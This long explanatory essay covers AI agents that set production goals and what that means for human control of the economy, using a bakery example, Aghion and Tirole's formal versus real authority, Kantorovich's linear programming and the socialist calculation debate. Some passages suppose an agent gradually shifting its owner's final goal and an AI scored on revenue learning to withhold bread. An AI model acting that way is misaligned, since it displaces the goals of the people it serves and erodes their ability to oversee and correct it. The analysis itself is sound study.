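# AI systems that set their own production goals, and human control of the economy

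## What it means for an AI to set production goals, routes and processes

Every economy involves decisions about what to produce, how much, by what methods and for whom. In most of the world today, people make these decisions, mostly inside businesses, and artificial intelligence (AI) does parts of the work that follows, such as forecasting sales or writing orders to suppliers. AI agents do more and more of that work. These are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, payments or software. They might also come to decide what businesses produce, and it is an open question whether people would still control the economy if that happened.

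In everyday language, "the AI runs the bakery" could describe a program that follows the owner's timetable exactly, or one that closes the bakery and rents out the building. A few definitions distinguish the two.

### Firms, owners, prices and plans

A firm is an organisation that buys inputs such as labour and flour, turns them into something else and sells the result. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets already coordinate production. He observed that price movements direct production outside the firm, through a series of exchanges, while an entrepreneur directs it inside. A bakery buys its oven at a market price, for example, but the owner decides who loads it.

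Prices coordinate people who never meet. When a drought makes wheat more expensive, bakers on another continent use less of it, even if they haven't heard of the drought.

Owners fund the firm, keep what remains after it pays its bills, and hold the right to decide how it uses its assets. In a large company, they exercise that right mostly indirectly. Aghion and Tirole (1997) point out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that shareholders decide directly on only a few matters, including mergers, changes to the company's charter and the election of directors.

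A plan is a set of linked decisions about how to use available resources, and market economies are full of them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described the dispute over economic planning as one about whether a single authority should plan for the whole economy or many individuals should divide the planning among themselves. An AI that plans for every bakery in a country raises a different problem from one that plans for a single bakery and is just one planner among many, even if the computation looks much the same.

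### One bakery, three levels of decision

A production goal is a decision about what to produce, how much and for whom. A bakery, for example, decides which kinds of bread to bake, how many loaves and for which buyers. It might make 400 loaves a day, 250 for walk-in customers and 150 for a nearby hospital.

The route is the chosen way to reach that goal, and it covers techniques, suppliers, sites and sequence. The bakery could buy flour from a local mill or a national wholesaler, use a stone-floored oven or one that holds whole racks of tins, and bake the hospital's bread before or after the shop's.

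The process is how work on the route runs from hour to hour, including when the night shift starts the mixer, how long the dough rests in cold weather, and what the staff do with a burnt batch.

An AI could take over a bakery's production goals, routes or processes without taking over the others. Shift-scheduling software handles process. An agent that compares flour mills and switches supplier works on the route. An agent that drops a hospital contract to make wedding cakes instead has set a production goal.

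The levels overlap, though. Suppose an oven fails at four in the morning and the bakery can make only 300 loaves. Whoever rearranges the shift, person or program, must decide whether the hospital or the shop goes short, and that is a decision about whom the bread is for. The owner thought she had handed over only the process, but she had handed over a production goal too. Equipment choices can also limit production goals. If a purchasing agent picks the oven built for tins, the bakery can't make round loaves for years.

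The three levels also don't rank decisions by importance. Baking twenty extra loaves on a Saturday is a production goal, but a trivial one. A decision's importance also depends on who is making it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of a delivery company. Hiring one driver is routine for the company, but taking the job may be a strategic choice for the driver.

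### Final goals, derived targets and control

The baker makes 400 loaves to serve another goal, perhaps covering the rent and earning a living. She may want that so she can raise her children or retire at sixty, or because she thinks a street ought to have a bakery. These reasons eventually end at a final goal, which someone wants for its own sake and from which other goals derive. The 400 loaves are a derived target, an interim goal that she set because it serves a higher one.

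Philosophers usually call the two kinds terminal and instrumental goals. "Higher" and "lower" are looser terms, since the same goal can be both. A weekly sales target is higher than the goal of finishing tonight's batch but lower than the annual profit target. Chin and colleagues use a hierarchy from management theory that ranks decisions, from lowest to highest, as operational, tactical and strategic. They add "ideals" above these, which answer the large "why" questions behind all the levels below.

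The distinction matters when circumstances change, because a sensible firm drops or changes a derived target once it stops serving the goal above it. If bad weather closes a road, the delivery company in the same paper can send the goods by other transport, delay them, or cancel the delivery if the alternative costs too much. Firms also sometimes stick to a target until it damages the goal it was meant to serve. The paper's example is the bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for the number of extra accounts customers opened that staff set up fake ones.

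Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to setting and getting goals, and name four conditions for it. Someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because the win was luck. On this definition, human control of the economy is people's ability to set goals for what the economy does and reliably achieve them.

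Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. For example, the owner of a profitable bakery may have full control of her income from it without having any control over which products it makes.

### How much "make a profit" leaves open

Suppose the owner gives an AI agent one instruction, to make as much profit as it can. If the bakery makes quantities q₁, q₂ and so on of its various products, sells them at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, and bears a total cost C that depends on all the quantities, then

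profit = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … − C(q₁, q₂, …)

This is an objective function, a formula that scores possible plans so that a computer can pick the best. It scores every list of quantities, and no product is preferred in advance, whether rye bread or frozen dough for supermarkets. If bread would earn 40,000 a year and letting the premises as a warehouse would earn 45,000, the best plan contains no bread. The owner has handed over the choice of production goal, route and process in one sentence. She has kept the end, because she can still spend the money on whatever she wanted it for.

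An AI could in principle set every production goal in an economy while every final goal stayed human. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a speculative 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company pursues profit, but it serves the final goals of people, almost none of whom want profit for its own sake. The inventor believes in technology as a force for good, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother gets a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

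Alexander then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, the chief executive with a program that runs the business, and the shareholders with an investment fund controlled by an algorithm. Finally, he removes the mother, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The instruction to make a profit is unchanged, but it no longer serves any human purpose.

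Alexander doubts that an economy would go all the way there except by accident. He argues that the first companies had to sell to people, later companies sold to those companies, and people should remain the shareholders of last resort. That seems right about where the money comes from, but it is less reassuring about what a company a hundred steps from any consumer does. Alexander concedes that if each layer is slightly out of line with the one below, the hundredth could be very far off.

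### Four cases of autonomy

How far an AI "sets goals" depends on what people have already fixed before it starts.

| Case | What people decide | What the AI decides | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing a human plan | The goal, the route and the steps | Details of timing | It sends the flour orders on the owner's list |
| Planning towards a human target | The production goal | Route and process | It finds the cheapest way to have 400 loaves ready by seven |
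| Setting derived targets under a human final goal | The end | Production goals and everything below them | Told to earn the owner a living, it settles on 300 loaves and 60 cakes |
| Choosing the final goal | At most, whether to switch it on | The end itself | It decides what the bakery is for |

The big change for shoppers comes when an AI starts to set derived targets, because it then decides what is on the shelf. This has begun on a small scale, with an AI "CEO" setting sales targets in one trial. Letting an AI choose the final goal is a more serious step for human control, because everything else follows from that goal.

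Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels for AI agents, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the observer level as one where the agent plans and acts over long periods and makes all decisions on its own.

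An agent can be highly autonomous without choosing its final goal. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and the user is whoever makes the initial request. Their running example uses the same request at every level of autonomy, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An agent could work on that report unsupervised for a month, and the user would still have chosen the subject. Conversely, an agent could ask for approval at every step even though the person approving no longer contributed any idea of what the work was for. How often a person steps in and who chooses the goals are separate matters, so a scale that measures one can mislead about the other.

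An older scheme, from the psychologist Donald Norman, comes closer. It divides the use of a computer into seven stages, from setting a goal and forming an intention, through planning and acting, to checking the result. According to *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), the researcher Lewis used these stages to classify agents, and called an agent "semi-autonomous" if it automates everything except setting the goal and forming the intention. In the bakery, such an agent would plan how to meet a target that a person had set.

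In Feng and colleagues' account, an agent's user can itself be an AI, which matters a good deal for a business. If a planning agent asks a purchasing agent for two tonnes of flour, the planning agent is the user, and no person set the target. Somebody has to trace the requests back up the chain to find the human goal, if there is one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, ran into the same difficulty when it defined AI. In 2023 its member countries removed the words "human-defined" from the definition's description of a system's objectives. The OECD's *What is AI?* maintains that the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human who began the system's development, though it grants that some systems develop their own sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. This claim is weaker than it looks, because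 the person who started a system did not necessarily choose what it pursues. The OECD also notes that when an objective is implicit in training data, the engineer may not know what it is.

An AI can set goals in any of these senses without being conscious. Chin and colleagues use a functional test, under which an AI sets goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, just as a corporation can "want" to maximise shareholder value though it feels nothing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that artificial agents cannot form true intentions. Questions about production don't depend on settling this dispute, because the AI orders the flour whether or not it has true intentions.

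An AI can set its own production goals while obeying its owner. For example, an owner who writes "earn me a living from this bakery" is asking the agent to set production targets.

### Who could change the goal, and would they know?

Borderline systems are easier to classify if we ask who could change the goal and whether that person would find out that it needed changing.

A baker lets dough rise in a cabinet that a thermostat keeps at 27 degrees. Chin and colleagues hold that a thermostat sets no goals of its own, because someone outside it sets the temperature. They are not entirely consistent, since elsewhere they describe a "smart" heater that burns out as having lost the ability to set further goals. The baker is in a strong position because she can turn the dial and will know by morning, from flat loaves, if she should.

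A less simple case is a stock-reordering program that orders flour whenever the stock falls below a threshold, typically the daily use multiplied by the days a delivery takes, plus a reserve. If the daily use is 100 kilograms, delivery takes three days and the reserve is 150 kilograms, the threshold is 450 kilograms. If the owner typed in that figure, the program carries out her plan. But if the program recalculates the figure each week from recent sales, then software that most people wouldn't call intelligent has set a derived target.

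The owner can still overrule the program, but she may not know when she should. Sales records omit customers who found an empty shelf and left. If 500 people a day wanted a loaf and the bakery made 400, the records would show 400 sales every day, and the program would keep ordering flour for 400. She would have to stand in the shop to see that some customers were leaving without bread.

Next comes a manager whom the owner has told only to maximise profit. The manager, human or AI, sets nearly every production goal, and the owner can replace the instruction whenever she likes. Here Aghion and Tirole supply the useful distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model the owner learns the merits of the available projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability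 e. An informed owner picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. An uninformed owner approves what an informed subordinate proposes, because she would probably do worse by guessing, and she receives αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two parties' interests match. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

As an illustration, if the owner looks properly into one decision in ten (E = 0.1) and an AI manager is well informed 95 per cent of the time, the AI has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of the decisions. If α is 0.9, the owner gets about 87 per cent of what she would get by choosing perfectly every time. If α is 0.5, she gets about 53 per cent. In both cases she has the same legal rights and signs off on decisions in the same way.

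Aghion and Tirole wrote about human organisations, and much of their paper concerns how to motivate a subordinate to gather information, which may not apply well to software. Their analysis of the uninformed superior does apply well. If anything, it understates the problem, because it assumes the owner knows α, which a real owner has to guess. The profit figure will not help her much. If she also wanted the neighbourhood to have bread but never said so, the accounts could look excellent in the year the neighbourhood stopped getting it.

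The hardest case is an agent that revises its own mandate, the written statement of what it should achieve and what it must not do. Suppose the owner told the agent in writing to run the shop on Mill Street, bake fresh bread daily and keep the business solvent. The council then closes the street for a year, so the agent shuts the shop and sells frozen dough to canteens.

If the owner wanted an income, the shop and the fresh bread were derived targets, and the agent did what the delivery company does when the road closes. But if she wanted a bakery on Mill Street and needed solvency only to keep it open, the agent replaced her goal with one of its own. The agent's action is the same in both cases, and the wording of the mandate is consistent with either.

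The owner can reverse the decision if she delegated it in the strict sense, meaning that she gave it to the agent but kept the right to take it back. She would certainly hear of it if the agent closed the shop overnight, but a slower change is harder to catch. Suppose the agent bakes a few loaves fewer each week, always for a sound reason, and sells a little more dough. Chin and colleagues call such gradual movement goal shift. Their example, which involves no AI, is a research community that began by trying to publish good research and ended up maximising the number of its publications. An owner could forbid goal shift by telling the agent that it may change any target but must ask before changing the final goal. To write that rule, she would first have to know which of her own goals was the final one, and she had no reason to work that out as long as the street stayed open.

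## How a production plan is computed and where its objective comes from

An owner who knows what she wants can use mathematics for much of the remaining planning. Linear programming is a method for finding the best use of limited resources. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich set it out in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939, English translation 1960). According to his Econlib biography, he shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on allocating resources.

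### Kantorovich's machines

The work began with a question from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust, which had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. Each machine handled each kind at a different speed, and the output had to contain the five kinds in set proportions, from 10 per cent of one to 36 per cent of another. The laboratory wanted to know how to divide each machine's day among the kinds of wood to produce as much as possible in those proportions. The calculated plan produced 5 per cent more than the obvious one, which was to split every machine's day in the same proportions as the output, and it needed no new equipment.

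Kantorovich explained the idea with a smaller workshop, which makes an item out of two parts, A and B. It has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of part A or 20 of part B, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and the automatic lathe 30 or 80. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. The automatic lathe is far better at part B, and the turret lathes give up the fewest of part B for each part A they make. If the automatic lathe makes only part B, the turret lathes make only part A, and the milling machines even out the numbers, the workshop finishes 86 items, about 11 per cent more.

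Common sense is enough to plan production in a very small workshop. For larger ones, Kantorovich estimated that the standard methods of his day would require solving tens of thousands or even millions of systems of equations. To avoid this, he looked for one number per part, a "resolving multiplier", which measures how much the part is worth to the plan.

In the small workshop, multipliers of 2 for part A and 1 for part B work. A turret lathe's day is then worth 20 × 2 = 40 on part A and 30 on part B, so it should make part A. The automatic lathe's day is worth 60 on part A and 80 on part B, so it should make part B. A milling machine's day is worth 20 on either part, so the milling machines can split their time. In the plywood problem, this approach cut the number of unknowns from 32 to 4. Kantorovich estimated that the calculation would take five or six hours by hand, and checking the answer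 10 to 15 minutes.

People carrying out a bad plan may not notice that it is bad. In another of Kantorovich's examples, three excavators have to complete three kinds of earthmoving. One way of dividing the work takes 282 hours and another takes 322, yet under the slower plan every machine is busy all the time and meets its official work norms. Kantorovich remarked that none of the usual indicators would reveal the waste.

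### Bread, chips and two scarce inputs

A linear programme consists of processes, the inputs and outputs of each, limits on what is available, and an objective function that scores the result. "Linear" means everything scales in proportion, so twice as much baking takes twice as much energy and makes twice as much bread.

Take a miniature economy that can make only bread and computer chips. A batch of bread sells at 4 and uses 2 units of energy and 1 machine-hour. A batch of chips sells at 5 and uses 1 unit of energy and 2 machine-hours. There are 100 units of energy and 80 machine-hours. For simplicity, prices stay fixed however much the economy makes. If z₁ is the number of batches of bread and z₂ the number of batches of chips, the problem is to make

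4z₁ + 5z₂

as large as possible, while keeping

2z₁ + z₂ ≤ 100 (energy)

z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 80 (machine-hours)

and neither quantity below zero.

An economy that makes only bread runs out of energy at 50 batches, worth 200. One that makes only chips runs out of machine-hours at 40 batches, also worth 200. The plan that uses up both inputs is 40 batches of bread and 20 of chips, worth 160 + 100 = 260. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape whose corners are these three plans and the plan to make nothing. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so 260 is the best this economy can do.

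### What one more unit is worth

The shadow price of a scarce input is how much the objective would rise if one more unit of that input were available. With one more unit of energy, the best plan would shift to 40⅔ batches of bread and 19⅔ of chips, raising the total value from 260 to 261, so the shadow price of energy is 1. One more machine-hour instead would raise the total to 262, so the shadow price of a machine-hour is 2.

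Now charge each process for its inputs at those prices:

| | Sells at | Energy used, at 1 | Machine-hours used, at 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chips | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Because both processes break even, it is easy to prove that no better plan exists. Each batch sells for exactly the shadow value of its inputs, so the value of any plan equals 1 × the energy it uses plus 2 × the machine-hours it uses. No plan can use more than 100 units of energy or 80 machine-hours, so no plan can be worth more than 100 + 160 = 260.

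Shadow prices also make it easy for an engineer to judge a new route without recomputing the whole plan or knowing anything about bread or chips. Suppose a proposed generator turns 1 machine-hour into 3 units of energy. The shadow price is 2 for a machine-hour and 1 for a unit of energy, so the generator gains 1 for each hour it runs, at least at first.

The shadow prices hold only within a range, however. The price of energy stays at 1 until the supply reaches 160 units. At that point the best plan is to make only bread, and more energy adds no value because machine-hours are the only limit on output.

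### When the price of chips doubles

Suppose the price of chips rises from 5 to 10 and nothing else changes. The old plan would now be worth 160 + 200 = 360. Making only chips, 40 batches of them, is worth 400, so the plan no longer includes bread.

The plan switches to chips alone when the chip price rises above 8, because two machine-hours can make either one batch of chips or two batches of bread, which are worth 8 together. Between 2 and 8, the plan stays at 40 and 20, and below 2 it switches to bread alone. A rise in the chip price from 5 to 7.99 would therefore leave the plan unchanged, but a further rise to 8.01 would end bread production.

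The shadow prices change too. With only chips in production, 60 units of energy go unused, so energy is worth nothing and a machine-hour is worth 5. A batch of bread would cost 5 to make and sell for 4. Running the generator was worthwhile at the old prices, but it would now cost 5 and produce energy worth nothing.

A real market would soften the jump. As bread became scarce, people would offer more for it, and the higher price would lead bakers to make some again. The program will respond this way only if its prices follow what people will pay. If someone typed in a price of 4 and nobody updates it, the program will keep leaving bread out of the plan.

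### An economy with no people in production

Kantorovich's examples involve factories and building sites. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026), the computer scientist David McAllester applies the same mathematics to an economy in which no person takes part in production or management. He asks whether such an economy would have to run on one central plan, or whether efficiency would require many competing agents.

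His model has a list of goods and a list of processes, each running at some rate zₖ. Nature supplies an endowment of some goods, such as land. The net production of good i is what remains after the processes have taken their inputs:

xᵢ = endowmentᵢ + Σₖ zₖ (outputₖᵢ − inputₖᵢ)

A plan is feasible if no xᵢ is negative, since the economy can't use up more of a good than it has. In the miniature economy, the endowments are 100 units of energy and 80 machine-hours. Under the original best plan, net production is 40 batches of bread and 20 of chips, with no energy or machine-hours left over.

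McAllester then divides goods by whether any is left for consumers. If the amount left, xᵢ, is above zero, the good's price pᵢ is the one at which people buy exactly that amount. If xᵢ is zero, the good is internal, like a car engine that isn't sold separately, and he sets its price at zero. The objective is total consumption weighted by price, or Σ pᵢxᵢ.

Pricing engines at zero means that they count only through the cars that people buy. The same reasoning applies to Scott Alexander's battery maker, which ends up serving only other automated companies. Suppose a closed loop of such companies uses some energy and delivers nothing to consumers. Its output adds nothing to the objective, and the energy it uses has a positive shadow price whenever energy is scarce. The loop as a whole then makes a loss, so it can't be part of an optimal plan.

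This protection depends on whose purchases set the prices. McAllester specifies human consumers. If automated companies could also bid as final buyers with their own money, their demand for chips would count as much as a family's demand for bread and could push the chip price past 8.

### The centre and the local agents

McAllester calls a plan optimal if no small feasible change to it would raise the value of consumption at current prices. He proves a theorem that he credits to Kantorovich. A plan is optimal in this sense if and only if there are shadow prices for the internal goods at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

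The proof uses a standard condition for a maximum under constraints, which here gives one equation for each process:

μₖ + Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ)(outputₖᵢ − inputₖᵢ) = 0

Here λᵢ is the shadow price of good i, which is zero for anything consumers can buy. The sum is the profit of process k at a rate of one, with internal goods valued at their shadow prices. The term μₖ is zero for a running process and zero or more for an idle one. So a running process must make zero profit, and an idle one would break even or make a loss if it ran.

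The optimality condition describes one central plan, while the break-even condition describes many separate businesses. The bakery's manager needs a price list and a recipe, and can ignore the chip factory. Someone should start or expand any process that would make a profit, and cut back any that makes a loss. McAllester finds it ironic that a Soviet economist who gave planners their main tool is also credited with showing that competing agents can do the same job.

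The theorem describes an economy that has already reached the best plan, and it gives no procedure for getting there. At prices of 4, 5, 1 and 2, for example, the bakery breaks even on 10 batches as well as on 40, so a manager who looked only at the prices would have no reason to prefer one to the other. McAllester expects a real system to make many small changes, each in a direction that raises the objective, with some processes making profits or losses along the way. Whether one large planner or many small agents would do this better remains open, and the answer depends a good deal on Hayek's question of who has the necessary information.

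### Where the model could go wrong

The model is linear, so it assumes that inputs rise in proportion to output, but a real oven takes nearly as much energy to heat half full as full. It is also static, with a fixed list of processes, whereas an automated economy would presumably keep inventing new ones. McAllester sets aside the fact that rich people's purchases count for more than poor people's, though he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

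A less obvious weakness of the optimality condition is that it covers only small changes. McAllester says that a plan could pass the test without being the best one, and that putting an internal good on sale might still improve it. Suppose the chip price in the miniature economy is 5 again, production starts at 40 batches of chips and no bread, and people have no use for raw energy. Bread's price in the model is then zero because none is on sale, and the 60 spare units of energy are also worth nothing. A machine-hour has a shadow price of 2.5, chips break even, and nobody could make a profit by baking. The plan passes the test, although it is worth 200 and the best plan is worth 260.

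People would pay 4 for a batch of bread, but they can't show it while the shops sell none. A planner who relied on the condition alone would never find this out. An entrepreneur might, by baking a few loaves and trying to sell them, and an automated economy would need some equivalent experiment.

McAllester also worries that an AI could pursue price-weighted consumption in ways that stop serving people as the economy changes, but he gives no example. It could happen if prices depend on supply. Suppose the price of a batch of bread rises by 0.2 for every batch withheld from sale. If selling 40 batches at a price of 4 brings in 160, selling 30 at a price of 6 brings in 180. An AI scored on total revenue would learn to make bread scarce, as a monopolist might.

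McAllester's condition avoids this because it uses current prices to value each small change, and at those prices withholding bread is a loss. But "maximise consumption weighted by price" is ambiguous, and a programmer could easily implement it as maximising total revenue.

### A faster way to solve the same problem

For a large economy, the shape would have too many corners for a computer to compare them all. The simplex method, long the standard algorithm, moves along the edges of the shape from corner to corner. In the miniature economy, it could go from making nothing to making 50 batches of bread, and from there to the best plan. Van de Panne and Rahnama show in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that Kantorovich's method is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing the next step.

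Theorists care about how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem, n. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) contrasts polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of n such as n², with exponential time, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion.

In November 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges always joins any two corners. The textbook simplex method therefore can't have a polynomial guarantee. Huiberts thinks this matters little in practice, partly because commercial software departs from the textbook in many ways. For example, it commonly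 alters the limits very slightly, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time.

The other result, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programmes, matters more here. Mathematicians have known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method that a computer can solve any linear programme in "weakly polynomial" time, but Huiberts explains that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data. If someone corrects the price of chips from 5 to 5.0371924, the method may need more steps, even though the economy is no larger. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on its steps that depends only on the number of processes and constraints. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists this algorithm among the results of 24 November.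 According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm solves the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics, and a proof-checking program has verified the result's key claims.

A guarantee about the worst case doesn't necessarily make everyday planning faster. Quanta Magazine notes that an earlier landmark result on the simplex method, by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, gave a polynomial bound that included a term raised to the power of 30. That bound is too high to be useful for scheduling a factory. Still, the new algorithm removes one theoretical doubt about whether a computer could handle a very large, detailed plan.

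A faster algorithm doesn't supply the objective. Any algorithm for linear programming starts from three sets of numbers, which in the miniature economy are the inputs each process needs, the limits of 100 and 80, and the weights of 4 and 5 that define the objective. Without the weights, a computer can still reject wasteful plans, such as 30 batches of bread and 10 of chips, because 40 and 20 gives more of both. But it has no basis for ranking 50 batches of bread and no chips against 40 batches of chips and no bread. More computing power doesn't help, because the weights can't be derived from the other numbers.

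An AI could also set the weights, perhaps by estimating them from sales or surveys. It would then be following a higher instruction, such as "give people what they pay for" or "give people what they say they want", and these can produce different weights. The weights would be targets derived from that instruction. If the AI chose the weights without a higher instruction, it would have chosen the final goal.

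### Who enters the weights

Kantorovich wrote that his objectives came from the Soviet state plan, which fixed the assortment of goods. An enterprise had to keep to the plan's proportions even if it produced more than the planned total. Under capitalism, he wrote, owners chose whatever gave the largest profit, and he wrongly concluded that most of the problems he studied didn't arise there. A company seeking profit has just as much reason to use its machines well, and McAllester describes linear programming as a tool for both companies and governments.

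Kantorovich's problems differed in how much they left to calculation. In the plywood problem, people had fixed the product mix, and the calculation mostly determined how to produce it. He also described a variant with no assigned mix, in which the aim is to maximize total value in roubles. In that variant, the calculation determines how much of each product to make, so it also sets the production goals.

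The same miniature economy, with the same machines and energy, gives very different results depending on what someone enters:

| Objective | Bread | Chips | Left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible, in equal numbers | 26⅔ | 26⅔ | 20 units of energy |
| Bread at 4, chips at 5 | 40 | 20 | Nothing |
| Bread at 4, chips at 10 | 0 | 40 | 60 units of energy |
| Bread at 4, chips at 1 | 50 | 0 | 30 machine-hours |

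The equal numbers could come from a ministry's order, and the 4 and 5 could be shop prices. The 10 might come from a government that wants to win a technology race, or the 1 from a government that wants to slow one down. Each plan correctly solves the problem that someone set.

Changing the chip weight from 5 to 10 ends baking, makes the generator pointless and leaves most of the energy unused. An auditor checking the new plan would find that chips broke even and that baking would lose money, as the theorem requires of an optimal plan. In a full economy the effects of such a change would spread much further, because every mine, power station and parts factory gets its value, through shadow prices, from the weights on final goods.

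## Whether AI could gather the knowledge a planner needs

The economy of bread and chips was easy to plan because the example supplied every number. In a real economy, someone has to find out how much energy a batch of bread takes, how many machine-hours are free this week and what people would pay for a loaf. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central planner could do this, and advances in AI have reopened the dispute. It is called the socialist calculation debate because the planner they had in mind was a socialist state.

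### The calculation debate

Mises (1920) made a famous case against planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He assumed that the state would own every capital good, meaning the machines, mines and materials used to make other things. Nobody would then buy or sell these goods, so they would have no market prices. Without prices, the planner could not add up the costs of two production methods in a common unit to tell which was cheaper.

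Mises accepted that the planner could set production goals. Citizens could still swap rationed cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods would have exchange values, and nobody needs a calculation to see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But he thought the planner would fail at choosing how to meet those goals, for example when deciding whether to get electricity from a river or extend a coal mine. Each option uses a different mix of labour, materials and time.

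The weak step in Mises's argument is the inference that nobody can put a value on a good that nobody sells. Kantorovich's shadow prices can be calculated for such goods from only the production recipes, the resource limits and the weights on final goods. Hayek accepted this, writing that even a single mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical index of value to each scarce resource. Only Mises's practical worry remains, that no one mind could survey so many methods of production, and it is weaker against a computer than against a ministry.

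The Polish economist Oskar Lange offered another answer in 1936, and it needed no computer. In his scheme, people choose their own jobs and purchases, while a planning board sets a price for every input other than labour. Managers take these prices as given, pick the cheapest method and expand until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board adjusts its prices in response to shortages and surpluses. Suppose it prices steel at 10, and mills offer 80 tonnes while factories ask for 120. It raises the price to 12, and mills offer 90 while factories ask for 110. At 14, supply and demand are both 100, so the board has found the right price by trial and error without knowing what anyone wanted the steel for.

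In a later essay, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now thought of the market as a computing device from the pre-electronic age.

Hayek questioned where planners would get the numbers for their equations. A shipper knows that a particular steamer will sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a particular machine is standing idle. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Much of it is lost in statistics, which combine things that differ in quality or location. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, like a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it, and let others adjust without knowing the cause, as when bakers use less wheat because a distant drought has raised its price.

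Lange's scheme is less vulnerable to this objection than it looks, because his managers keep their local knowledge and the board sees only shortages and surpluses. But the managers may have little reason to use that knowledge well. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the managers and stop them from cheating, and thought the scheme would need a very large number of controllers to check their calculations.

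### Computing, collecting and discovering

The debate treats three problems as one. A planner has to compute the best plan from the numbers it has, collect numbers that other people have, and discover facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether people on a particular street would buy rye bread with figs in it.

Computing once looked hopeless. In the foreword to the same edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, who joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the following year. Computers have improved since then. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved the basic equations for 2,600 interlinked sectors in under a hundredth of a second. These equations are

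x = Ax + d

where x is the total output of each sector, Ax is what the sectors use up themselves, and d is what remains for final buyers. If the power industry uses a fifth of its own output, for example, it has to generate 100 units to deliver 80. A sector is much coarser than a product, and a real plan would need constant revision. Even so, computing now looks like the easiest of the three problems.

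Discovering knowledge is probably the hardest task. Lange partly conceded this when he pointed out that a television industry creates the demand for television sets, rather than the reverse. Planners therefore can't tell from current prices whether to build such an industry. He concluded that planners should decide on such investments as a matter of policy, but this doesn't explain how they would know which ones to make.

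### Who should decide, the shop or headquarters?

AI could make the biggest difference to collecting knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what would happen inside an organisation if it did. The model is about decision rights, which come with ownership. For example, whoever owns an oven decides how to use it in situations that no contract covers.

For example, a bakery chain might have a headquarters and two shops, each with its own manager. All three parties put in effort that a contract can't specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the earnings by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. A manager who owns her shop could earn something on her own if she fell out with headquarters. This raises her share of what her effort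 produces, so she works harder. If headquarters owns both shops, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate them.

Let g be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let s be the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

g > 1 + 3s

If s is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent for central ownership to be better, though a smaller gain can be enough in some cases, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

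The result changes if each manager is the only one who knows her neighbourhood, and her oven is useless without that knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other shop's oven no longer helps, because headquarters lacks the knowledge needed to use it. If headquarters owned the shops, it would gain nothing and the managers would still lose their fallback, so the managers should own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

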